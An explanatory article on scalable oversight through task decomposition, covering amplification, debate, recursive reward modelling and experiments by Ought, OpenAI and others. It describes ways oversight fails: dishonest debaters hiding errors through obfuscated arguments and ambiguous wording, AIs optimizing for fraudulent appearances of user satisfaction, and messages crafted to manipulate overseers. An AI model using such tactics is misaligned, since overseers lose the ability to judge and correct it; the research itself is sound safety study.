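# Whether people can still follow AI oversight that is split into subtasks when the work becomes very complex

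## How a person can oversee AI work by checking its parts

People supervise an AI model during training by comparing or scoring its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Once the model is in use, people supervise it by checking what it produces. Both tasks require people to tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods rely on *decomposition*, in which a person or an AI splits a task or claim into smaller ones whose answers together settle it, and the person judges the smaller ones.

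It is unclear whether checking the parts still works when the job is very large or intricate. The parts may be hardly easier to check than the whole, there may be too many of them, or nobody may know how the answers fit together. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still listed as an open question which tasks can be usefully broken into parts.

### Work that nobody can judge whole

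*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons a person may be unable to evaluate a result. The result may be very technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. It may consist of a huge number of values, like the internal activations of a neural network, or take years to show its effects, like a new gene in an ecosystem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy as another example.

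Expense can have the same effect. Most readers can judge a summary of a novel, but only after reading the novel. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) estimates that collecting human judgements this way costs over 50 times as much as collecting them on parts of the book. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI mediator condenses 1,000 people's opinions into one group statement. A reader who wants to know whether the mediator made up some of those opinions has a lot to check, even though no single opinion is hard to understand.

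An overseer may lack time or ability, and definitions of scalable oversight differ in which they stress. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites both kinds. The 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues concerns using limited human oversight well, while the 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Splitting work into subtasks can replace one impossible judgement with many easy ones, which helps an overseer who lacks ability but can make a shortage of time worse.

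Scoring an AI on something easier to judge than its actual work can reward deception. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI trained on how satisfied its users say they are. Reported satisfaction is easy to measure and usually tracks real benefit, but an AI that optimizes hard for it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard, which is that feedback on an AI's output should be as good as if the person had understood all the reasons behind that output. People need the AI's help to get anywhere near this standard. For example, the AI might point to the few lines of a contract that contain a flaw, so that the person only has to judge those lines against what they wanted the contract to do.

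### Three proposals from 2018

In *iterated amplification*, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person answers a hard question with several copies of an AI as assistants. The person asks a subquestion that would help, reads the AI's answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering the original question. The AI then trains to give that answer directly, and the improved AI assists in the next round. The person decides which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies, but needs to see only small pieces of the material. In the 2018 experiments, however, a hand-written algorithm took the person's place and split up five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Christiano and colleagues say these experiments don't show whether humans can split interesting real tasks.

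*Recursive reward modelling*, from Leike and colleagues, starts with a reward model, which learns from a user's feedback how good a result is and then scores an AI agent's work during training. When results become too hard for the user to evaluate, agents already trained on narrower jobs assist. For an agent learning to write fantasy novels, the assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace the characters' development and assess the flow of the prose. The user reads these reports and decides how good the novel is. With each round, the user leaves more of the detailed evaluation to the assistants.

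In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe in *AI safety via debate*, two AIs argue against each other. Each AI states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human *judge* reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The judge sees only the one line of dispute that the debaters pursued, not every argument that bears on the question. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test case by case.

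The proposals also differ in who does the splitting. Basic amplification needs a person who can think of the right subquestions. In debate, the AIs find the points of dispute, which Irving and colleagues count as an advantage when good subquestions are too hard for people to come up with. This also gives a dishonest debater some control over how the question is split. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols like these in production.

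### The tree, its leaves and the aggregation rule

Splitting a task into *subtasks*, and those into smaller subtasks, produces a tree. A *leaf* is a subtask that isn't split further and that a person judges directly. Wu and colleagues sketch a tree for a report on climate change interventions. One subtask is to list the most promising interventions, and below it are simpler questions, such as how effective reducing food waste would be. An argument can be split into *subclaims* in the same way.

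Christiano and colleagues draw a larger tree for the choice between two designs for a public transit system. They divide the top question into usefulness, cost and risks. They then divide usefulness into particular needs, capacity and general performance, and divide performance into questions such as how often the system will break down and what the last mile of a journey will cost. They leave the sketch unfinished after 17 entries on the third level, with the risks not yet divided.

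Checking by parts also requires an *aggregation rule*, which turns the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole. The rule for a proof is that every step must be true, so one false step invalidates it. A debate about a proof can therefore be short, because a debater who knows of a false subclaim can lead the judge straight to it, and the judge can ignore the rest of the tree. If every task splits into ten and the splitting goes four levels deep, the tree has 10,000 leaves, but a debate that follows one branch makes four choices and ends at a single leaf. Following one branch would not be enough if the rule were that a majority of five subclaims must be true, because the opponent would have to show that three were false. The transit question has no fixed rule. Somebody has to weigh costs against benefits and decide which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues accept that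 these are value judgements.

### A disputed code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An AI produces a large, complex pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program). A human expert could review every line, but that is slow, so a second AI reviews it and tries to point out flaws.

The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI traces the function on that input step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program borrows), and claims that the library does not behave as the coding AI said. The coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live program uses a different version from the one documented. The human judge looks up which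 version the program uses. This takes a moment, and the judge does not need to read or understand the pull request.

The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and much depends on the reviewer. The judge has established one fact about one library, which settles the dispute over the function but leaves the rest of the pull request unexamined. The judge can trust the rest only to the extent that the reviewer would have pointed out any worse problem it knew of there. If the reviewer suspects the code is broken but cannot find where, it has no specific fact, such as a version number, for the judge to check.

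### Four places where a person can lose the thread

Even the smallest parts of a task may be too hard to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to one inference. They agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, and the judge must decide whether it follows that this free functor is unique. A judge who knows some basic mathematics can see that it does without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and it should, because the judge could miss a flaw that depends on what those terms mean. Other parts cannot be settled by logic alone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*,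 ask how much a given experiment matters for deciding whether a new AI is pursuing a hidden objective. Experts may disagree about that however finely the rest of the work is split. Bowkis and colleagues add that splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how far that holds for this kind of research is unknown.

Splitting a task may leave something out or mislead the person checking it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) divides the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways in which the two might interact. If the last item is left out, a person can judge the other two perfectly while the network stays open to a combined attack. Leike and colleagues want the split to cover everything, because an AI in training may change any aspect that nobody assesses in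 arbitrary ways. They suggest having a second agent look for omissions, which helps only if that agent is good at noticing them. Wu and colleagues produced book summaries by summarising sections and then summarising the summaries, but the results often missed important details or the broader context. A debater can also choose a split that hides an error. This is one source of *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a few flawed steps that neither side can locate.

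Even when the split is complete, combining the answers may not give a sound conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true, and a person judges each one correctly 99 times in 100, the chance of judging all of them correctly is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, provided the mistakes are independent. This calculation does not hold for *correlated errors*, which tend to occur together because they share a cause, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing protocols do not deal with such errors satisfactorily. In 2018, Irving and colleagues were also unsure whether debating a summary of the evidence gives the right result in general, though it works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition.

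There may also be too many parts to check. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of teaching notes from a 2023 course in Paris, describes someone who knows no physics trying to answer a question about field theory with 100 assistants, each of whom has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of their own. The 10,000 assistants in the bottom layer alone would work a total of 2,500 hours. The 2018 proposals avoid this problem by not having people check most of the smallest subtasks. Amplification trains a second model to imitate the person's choices, and debate follows a single branch. This saves the person time, but they have to trust the model that imitates them or whatever chose the branch. Even one branch can be too long. Irving and colleagues describe a debate of 100 statements with a judge who can only take in three at a time. In theory that judge may still be good enough, much as an amateur can referee a game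 of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score, but they suspect that real people would make more mistakes this way.

### What makes a situation very complex

The most familiar difficulty is the size of the work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human overseers long before AI can produce work that experts cannot understand. Their evidence includes remarks from people inside the companies, such as an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. A few such remarks cannot establish which problem will come first, but they do show that overseers can fall behind on work they would understand if they read it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also treats speed and expertise as separate obstacles, saying that supervision is hard to scale both when an agent acts faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's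 field.

Unfamiliar concepts make work hard to check, even in small parts. A novel is long, but each page is easy to read, whereas the inference about functors fits in four lines and most people could study it for a week without learning whether its premises are true. Adding reviewers does not help if none of them understands the concept. Bowkis and colleagues expect that AI-written safety assessments could at first resemble human ones and then drift towards concepts and structures that people do not recognise. To rely on such a concept, a debater would have to convince the judge that it is sound, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this might be impossible.

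The remaining source is interaction among many agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, describing a way of working in which hundreds to thousands of agents run at once, AI starts most of them, and the human steps in only for exceptions. Among 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and among 1,000 there are 499,500, not counting effects that involve three or more agents. An overseer who splits the work agent by agent will miss these interactions unless someone makes them a separate subtask, as OpenAI did with the servers and routers.

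## Experiments in splitting tasks into parts a person can follow

Researchers can test whether small parts add up to a complex piece of work without an advanced AI, by giving the parts to people and looking at the result. The non-profit research organisation Ought began doing this in 2018, under the name *factored cognition*. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems through small, mostly context-free contributions from people "who don't know the big picture". In its strongest form, the factored cognition hypothesis is that steps like these are enough for any task.

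Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, require that somebody be able to do such a step without knowing anything about the wider task. For example, a person could work on part of a hard physics problem without knowing that it concerns physics. Ordinary teams also divide their work, but their members usually know what the team is making, so successful companies and laboratories are only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

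The hypothesis is about what a system built from small steps can do, not whether it stays honest, but oversight depends on both. If splitting tasks makes an AI much less capable than its competitors, developers will have a strong reason to train AIs some other way, even if the small steps are easy to check.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

Paul Christiano, the first author of the iterated amplification proposal, described an ideal version of factored cognition in 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano named this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

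Nobody could run HCH with real people. If each copy asks ten questions, the sixth level below Hugh holds a million copies. Christiano meant HCH as a definition. He thought it was the best available way to say precisely what a person's judgement would be after ideal reflection, though he added that it had plenty of problems. HCH also sets a limit on amplification that trains a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. If everything went perfectly, the training would approach HCH, so this kind of amplification cannot do a task that HCH cannot do.

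### Short questions are safer but may not be enough

Christiano later argued for keeping the questions very small, mainly to guard against manipulation rather than to make them easy. A long message might contain an argument clever enough to make a careful person sabotage the work. Christiano calls such a message an attack, and a short, simple question leaves less room for one. Asking ten copies of that person does not help, because all ten read the same message and fall for it.

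He compares the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single person with that of the questions the group does not split any further. If the questions are simpler than the attack, nobody in the group sees anything complex enough to compromise them. An attacker must then find something more complex that works on the whole group. A group made up of such groups should be even harder to attack.

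To measure complexity, Christiano imagines drawing questions at random, in the various ways a well-meaning person might. He defines a question's complexity as minus the logarithm of the probability of drawing it, so rarer questions are more complex. Half of the time, the draw picks a subquestion that comes up in answering some other random question. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up in answering both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, so it tends to be more probable, and therefore simpler, than either question.

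Under one definition, splitting a question reduces complexity as long as nobody could guess the original question from a subquestion. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the question it came from, as if at least 32 equally likely questions could have led to it. Christiano did not think this definition was right and expected a better one to replace it.

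Limiting the information in a subquestion makes it safe but also removes its context. Christiano gives the example of translating a French sentence when no worker may see the whole sentence. The translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of splitting, the workers know no French and can only suggest looking words up in a dictionary. The human overseer can then answer perhaps the billion most common questions and nothing else. This limited overseer is *universal* if enough copies of it, working together, could still become arbitrarily capable, setting aside problems that need knowledge they lack. Nobody knows whether a set of questions small enough to be safe is also large enough to be universal. Christiano suggests that the group could make up for lost skills by consulting outside sources, including human experts, but each source brings back some of the risk of manipulation.

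Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 2 million test questions a year. He thought a modest effort to look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would make a test equivalent to 100 million random questions feasible. These figures are one researcher's intuitions about a test he proposed, so they don't establish how large a question can safely be.

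Small questions that are harmless on their own can also combine badly. If one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour would best satisfy those wants, the group may end up optimizing for a fixed idea of the user's wishes and no longer accept correction. Christiano considered this an open problem that the workers' individual good sense would not solve.

### Knowledge that does not fit into a subtask

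The translator's difficulty comes from relying on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot spell out. Someone who learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but cannot list the steps, so they have no steps to give to assistants. Reviewing work may also depend on tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced editor can notice that a chapter drags before identifying any sentence that slows it down.

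*AGISF Week 4* adds two further doubts. The first is that some work is serial, meaning one step has to wait for another. Sorting a list, for example, takes successive rounds, and their number grows with the logarithm of the list's length. This limits how fast a group can finish, but not whether it can. The second doubt comes from a 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs, whom strong players helped to coordinate. The course notes conclude that good intuition matters more than extra workers. However, the match is weak evidence about splitting tasks, because the crowd voted on whole moves instead of dividing the position into questions.

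Defenders of factored cognition reply that a single person who thought about a problem for a hundred years would also work through one subproblem after another, so splitting the problem cannot itself be the obstacle. But that person could use everything they had learned so far to choose and answer the next question, whereas a copy of Hugh knows only what he knew at the start and what the question contains. *AGISF Week 4* also points to the moon landings, which no one could have achieved alone. The landings show that divided work can accomplish a great deal, though the engineers had years of training and knew they were building a rocket.

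Another defence is that small trials could never settle the matter. A few dozen people with a few hours each would not solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they had not read, but the hypothesis predicts success only for much larger trees of subtasks, probably with software that reuses earlier answers. This is a fair reply, but it also means that no affordable experiment is likely to refute the hypothesis. A weaker claim is easier to test and matters more for oversight. As the course notes point out, splitting tasks might help people check the work of a roughly human-level AI even if not every task can be done this way.

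### Programming in ten-minute shifts

By July 2018, Ought (2018) had run only informal trials of its task-splitting software, Mosaic, with one user at a time. Goldhaber and Evans report a larger experiment that autumn, in which volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes with the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Then another player who had seen none of the earlier work took over for ten minutes. The relay continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

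The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. Goldhaber and Evans thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, a single programmer would have finished all 40 in 13 to 60 hours. However, Goldhaber and Evans ran no proper comparison with people working alone. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so some chains may have stopped too early.

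A part of a task can be very short and still be too hard to judge. The longest relay had 41 players, who made substantial progress, but one line of code that set a single digit incorrectly stayed in the program until the end. Anyone could have read the line in seconds, but seeing the mistake required understanding both the problem and the rest of the program, and none of the players who worked on it found the error in ten minutes.

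One participant later described opening ten-page documents of failed attempts that took the whole shift to read and had no clear next step. Players made the best progress when an earlier player had left a job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also did work that a lone programmer would mostly avoid. They began labelling their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their shifts tidying the document.

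The relay tested whether people can do the smallest parts of a task and whether they can create parts that stand alone, and both were difficult. The website checked the answers, so the relay did not test whether people can combine judgements about someone else's work. Nobody was trying to mislead the players, and one good programmer could have solved any of the puzzles. Goldhaber drew no conclusion about the hypothesis, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures. Ought did not continue the relays. Goldhaber used some of what he had learned to design templates for group forecasting, and in 2019 Ought ran experiments in Mosaic in which each user saw only one node of a tree.

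### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, had people judge work in parts instead of producing it, which is closer to oversight. An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The employee then made the best case for the claim, supporting it with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second employee added quotations that counted against the steps in the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A judge of the top step had to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was as a result.

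The experiment combined judgements of individual steps using the rule for proofs, which requires every step to hold. At least four people judged each step. The analysis covered 49 reviews, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements in all. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of the original 51.

With subclaims and quotations, the best version classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69 per cent. Calling every claim false would have scored 51 per cent. That version accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 true ones. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so the result was promising by its own standard.

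The result depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates, and Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. In the best setting, the decision on each step rested almost entirely with its most sceptical judge, and the step passed if that judge thought it more than 23 per cent likely to hold. When the median judge decided and the threshold was 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent. Judges given the same step and evidence often disagreed widely. They also tended to be too credulous, giving most steps an average estimate above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. Because the judges shared this bias, averaging more opinions would not correct it.

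Ought also examined the nine false claims that passed at a middling setting. In eight of them, judges had missed that a key piece of evidence was absent. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its heated reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. The person arguing against the claim could only quote the review, and no quotation could show that this connection was missing.

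Other errors arose because the evidence was spread out. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, rested on quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but rebuttals were limited to 200 characters, and no passage that short was enough to show it. Some true claims failed for the same reason. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film sound innovative without ever using the word.

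The experiment therefore tested three ways that oversight by parts can fail. The smallest steps were often still hard to judge, the split could hide a gap between true subclaims and a false conclusion, and the aggregation rule magnified disagreements among the judges. The trees had about four steps each, so the experiment could not test the effect of having too many parts. It also could not test work beyond human ability, because anyone could have settled a claim by reading a one-page review. The results did not establish that deeper splitting helps. Trees with subclaims scored 69 per cent, against 65 per cent for trees with quotations alone, but this was a difference of only two claims, and some judges of the deeper trees had more text to read. The same employee also chose each claim and built the case for it, which may have favoured claims that split well.

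Ought had hoped to try trees five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books. Its later work moved from human workers to language models. The *Factored Cognition* primer describes programs, called recipes, that break a task down. It recommends building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and supervise directly. Ought also built Elicit, a research assistant that splits reviews of scientific literature into subtasks.

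An early test by the research group EleutherAI gave the small steps to a model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, worked out nested arithmetic expressions either all at once or one step at a time. With one level of nesting, it was right 66 per cent of the time when working in steps and 15 per cent when working all at once. With three levels, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. Splitting the task helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell sharply as the number of steps grew, because every step had to be right. The absolute figures are for a model that is long out of date.

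### Summaries of summaries

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much larger trial on summarizing books, a task that splits naturally into parts. They built each book's summary from summaries of its sections. A person could judge any single step by comparing a summary with the text it summarized, which was either a section of the book or a set of earlier summaries.

This keeps the leaf tasks easy to judge, but it helps less with how the parts fit together. A detail in an early chapter may look trivial until the ending shows why it mattered, and by then the summary of that chapter may have dropped it. Each summary can be fair to its own input while the final one fails to capture the plot. This is one possible explanation for the gaps that Wu and colleagues found in their summaries, which *AGISF Week 4* treats as a possible general limit of splitting. The weakness resembles the one in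 Ought's film claims, where the missing connection lay between the parts.

OpenAI also proposed using the chapter summaries to help people judge the summary of a whole book. This saves the judges a lot of reading, but they depend on the same model for their knowledge of the book. If that model left a murder out of its summary of chapter three, a judge who reads only the chapter summaries has no reason to notice that the final summary omits it too.

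Books are a useful test because researchers can ask people who have read the whole novel how good the summary is. Nobody could make this check for work that no person could understand even with unlimited time, so the experiment is mainly evidence about saving readers' time. OpenAI called the experiment the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. It later trained models to write critiques of answers, an approach closer to debate and recursive reward modelling.

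### Sending uncertain subtasks to people

By 2026 AI models could split tasks and do most of the answering, so researchers could ask which parts still needed a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions came from nine existing datasets and covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. Excluding one dataset that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini answered 69 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a majority vote of the human participants.

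For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, the researchers tried giving people subtasks. The model split each question into parts, nine on average, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined all the answers into a final answer. Because people worked only on the doubtful parts, having many parts did not burden them much. But they had to trust the model to split the question, choose which parts they saw and combine the answers.

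The results varied sharply by task. Compared with that of people working unaided, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that needed web searches, 25 points on questions about long stories and 18 points on very hard academic questions. It fell by almost 42 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and did not change on any of the three deception datasets. The samples were small. The least confident tenth of GPQA Diamond, for example, is only about 15 questions, so a few answers can change the result substantially.

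On long stories, GPT-5-mini sent people only 0.5 per cent of the subtasks. Participants could also change its confident answers, but most of the gain in accuracy probably came from the AI's own work on the parts. The gain is therefore very weak evidence about whether people can oversee the AI.

The deception results show more clearly how a split can fail. Some of the material was conversations in which an AI might be pursuing a hidden aim. When the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about whether the gardening advice was right. None were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every part correctly without considering that question. Better instructions might fix this omission, but routing by confidence would remain a problem. On the deception datasets, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so an overseer who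 sees only the parts an AI is unsure about will miss its confident errors.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, with explanations. This helped by 17 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong, which suggests that people mostly followed it. They found no such pattern with subtasks and attribute this to participants answering without seeing the model's answers, but elsewhere in the paper they say that participants did see them. The result would show that splitting protects people's independence only if participants had not seen the answers.

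Over the full test set, the best combination of AI and human answers to subtasks scored 69.2 per cent, against 68.9 per cent for the AI alone. The study was far too small to detect a difference that small. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions. Every question also had a known answer, so the study can show how laypeople compare with an AI that usually beats them, but not how experts would do on problems that no human has solved.

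### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cannot be split into parts. For example, a patient's symptoms may have a cause in any of several branches of medicine, and no doctor knows them all. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) keep such questions whole and divide the judging among specialists. A cardiologist who cannot identify the illness may still be able to say that it is not a heart disease. Yin and colleagues use many such judgements to estimate how often an AI is right, without anyone having to know the correct answers.

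The method needs questions with a fixed list of options, each of which belongs to one specialist. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes gives them the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong option, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones because the specialist was picked at random.

Suppose there are four options, and the specialist has rejected one of the three wrong ones. A right answer is never the rejected option, and a wrong answer is the rejected option a third of the time. If the AI picks the rejected option on 10 per cent of the questions, it must be wrong on about 30 per cent and right on about 70 per cent. For K options, the estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the rejected option.

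A "not this" judgement carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them. To reach the same precision, it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A of these judgements for each correct answer they replace, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's true accuracy. That is about four with four options and an accuracy of 70 per cent, and 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20 per cent. Splitting up the expertise can therefore bring back the problem of too many judgements to collect, especially on hard questions with many possible answers.

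Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on existing datasets. For medical abstracts, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 69 per cent from rejections alone and 70 per cent from correct answers. For 496 Japanese financial reports, which the AI had to sort into 16 industries, the estimates were 11 per cent from rejections and 19 per cent from correct answers, with wide margins of error that narrowed on a larger version of the set. Estimates that combined a few correct answers with many rejections were more stable. Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, they tried two ways of scoring the agents and reported whichever did better.

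No specialists took part in the experiment. The researchers generated the rejections from known answers, so every simulated expert was perfectly reliable. This tested the arithmetic of combining answers, but not whether the individual judgements are too hard for people. Real experts make mistakes, which would count against the AI when it was right. If specialists wrongly rejected one in ten of the correct answers in their own fields, an AI with four options and a true accuracy of 70 per cent would appear to score about 64 per cent. The error would be largest for an AI that knew more than the specialists, which is the case the method is meant for.

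The method also measures an AI's average performance over many questions, so it cannot tell a doctor whether to trust one patient's diagnosis, unless the AI happens to name the option that a specialist has ruled out. Yin and colleagues suggest extending it to software faults, with each engineer confirming that a bug does not come from their own component. That works if exactly one component is at fault. If the bug arises only when two components that each work correctly interact, every engineer can truthfully rule out their own component, and no options remain.

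## Debates in which each step looks sound and the conclusion is false

The judges in Ought's experiment could have settled any claim about a film by reading a one-page review. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI gave its judges physics questions that were too hard for them to answer alone. People played the AIs in debates, and the team looked for rules under which the honest side would reliably win.

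In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) explain the purpose of debate by imagining a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the physicist's answers look. The physicist has no reason to do more than look right, and neither does an AI trained on people's impressions of its answers. Rules that keep an expert honest with a layperson might therefore also work for an AI that knows more than its overseers.

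### Physics questions for judges who don't know physics

In each debate, two debaters who understood the problem argued before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other tried to win with a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water with or without a bubble. The team learned to avoid questions like one about a slinky, a loose spring toy, because the debaters could not easily explain its behavior, even though videos showed it clearly.

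The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. In theory the honest side should almost always win, so a small but statistically significant advantage for honesty would not have been enough. Early debates, in which the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, fell well short. Crowd workers rushed through the transcripts. Smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were also unreliable. The team later screened its judges, accepting people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

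After each failure, the team changed the rules and tried again, mostly with its own members as debaters. This method finds problems quickly but does not measure how often they occur.

### Tricks that better rules could stop

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters often avoided the question. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered, and the two sides ended up repeating their best points.

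The team responded with structured rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the only subject of the next round, so the dishonest debater can no longer change the subject. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

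Somebody still has to choose which objection to pursue. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation is worth pursuing. The debaters know, but a dishonest one could keep choosing pointless objections until the debate ended in a draw. Under a later rule, the debater who chooses loses a small part of their score. Barnes explained the reasoning to Filan in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Exposing a real mistake wins the lost points back, so a debater who knows of one can choose several times, while a debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake.

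Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each true but misleading together. The honest side could not answer by disputing a single claim, so the team let the debaters also argue about which answer was better given everything in the round.

Ambiguous words were harder to deal with. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when an air bubble escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the amount displaced does not increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

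The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that helps its case. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever part that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. An AI is easy to copy in this way, but with people, the team had to let debaters replay earlier rounds or bring in a teammate who had seen only the start of the debate.

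Declaring a winner can reward exaggeration when a claim is uncertain. Suppose a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge picks whoever came closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced winning and losing with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities on average. Under a logarithmic rule, for example, exaggerating gains the dishonest debater about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points when it is false, which lowers that debater's average score.

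Another change dealt with claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true but not know which is false. Giving each a 50 per cent probability would suggest a one-in-four chance that both are true. The debater can now say instead that A is 50 per cent likely and that B is certainly false if A is true. The probabilities are then consistent, but the debater still doesn't know which claim to attack.

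### An error that neither side can find

Barnes ran into this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was sure that without friction both jets would reach equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one jet would reach further. By Bernoulli's principle, fluid that flows faster has lower pressure, which suggested that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and higher pressure makes water squirt further. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not say where it went wrong when she played the honest side.

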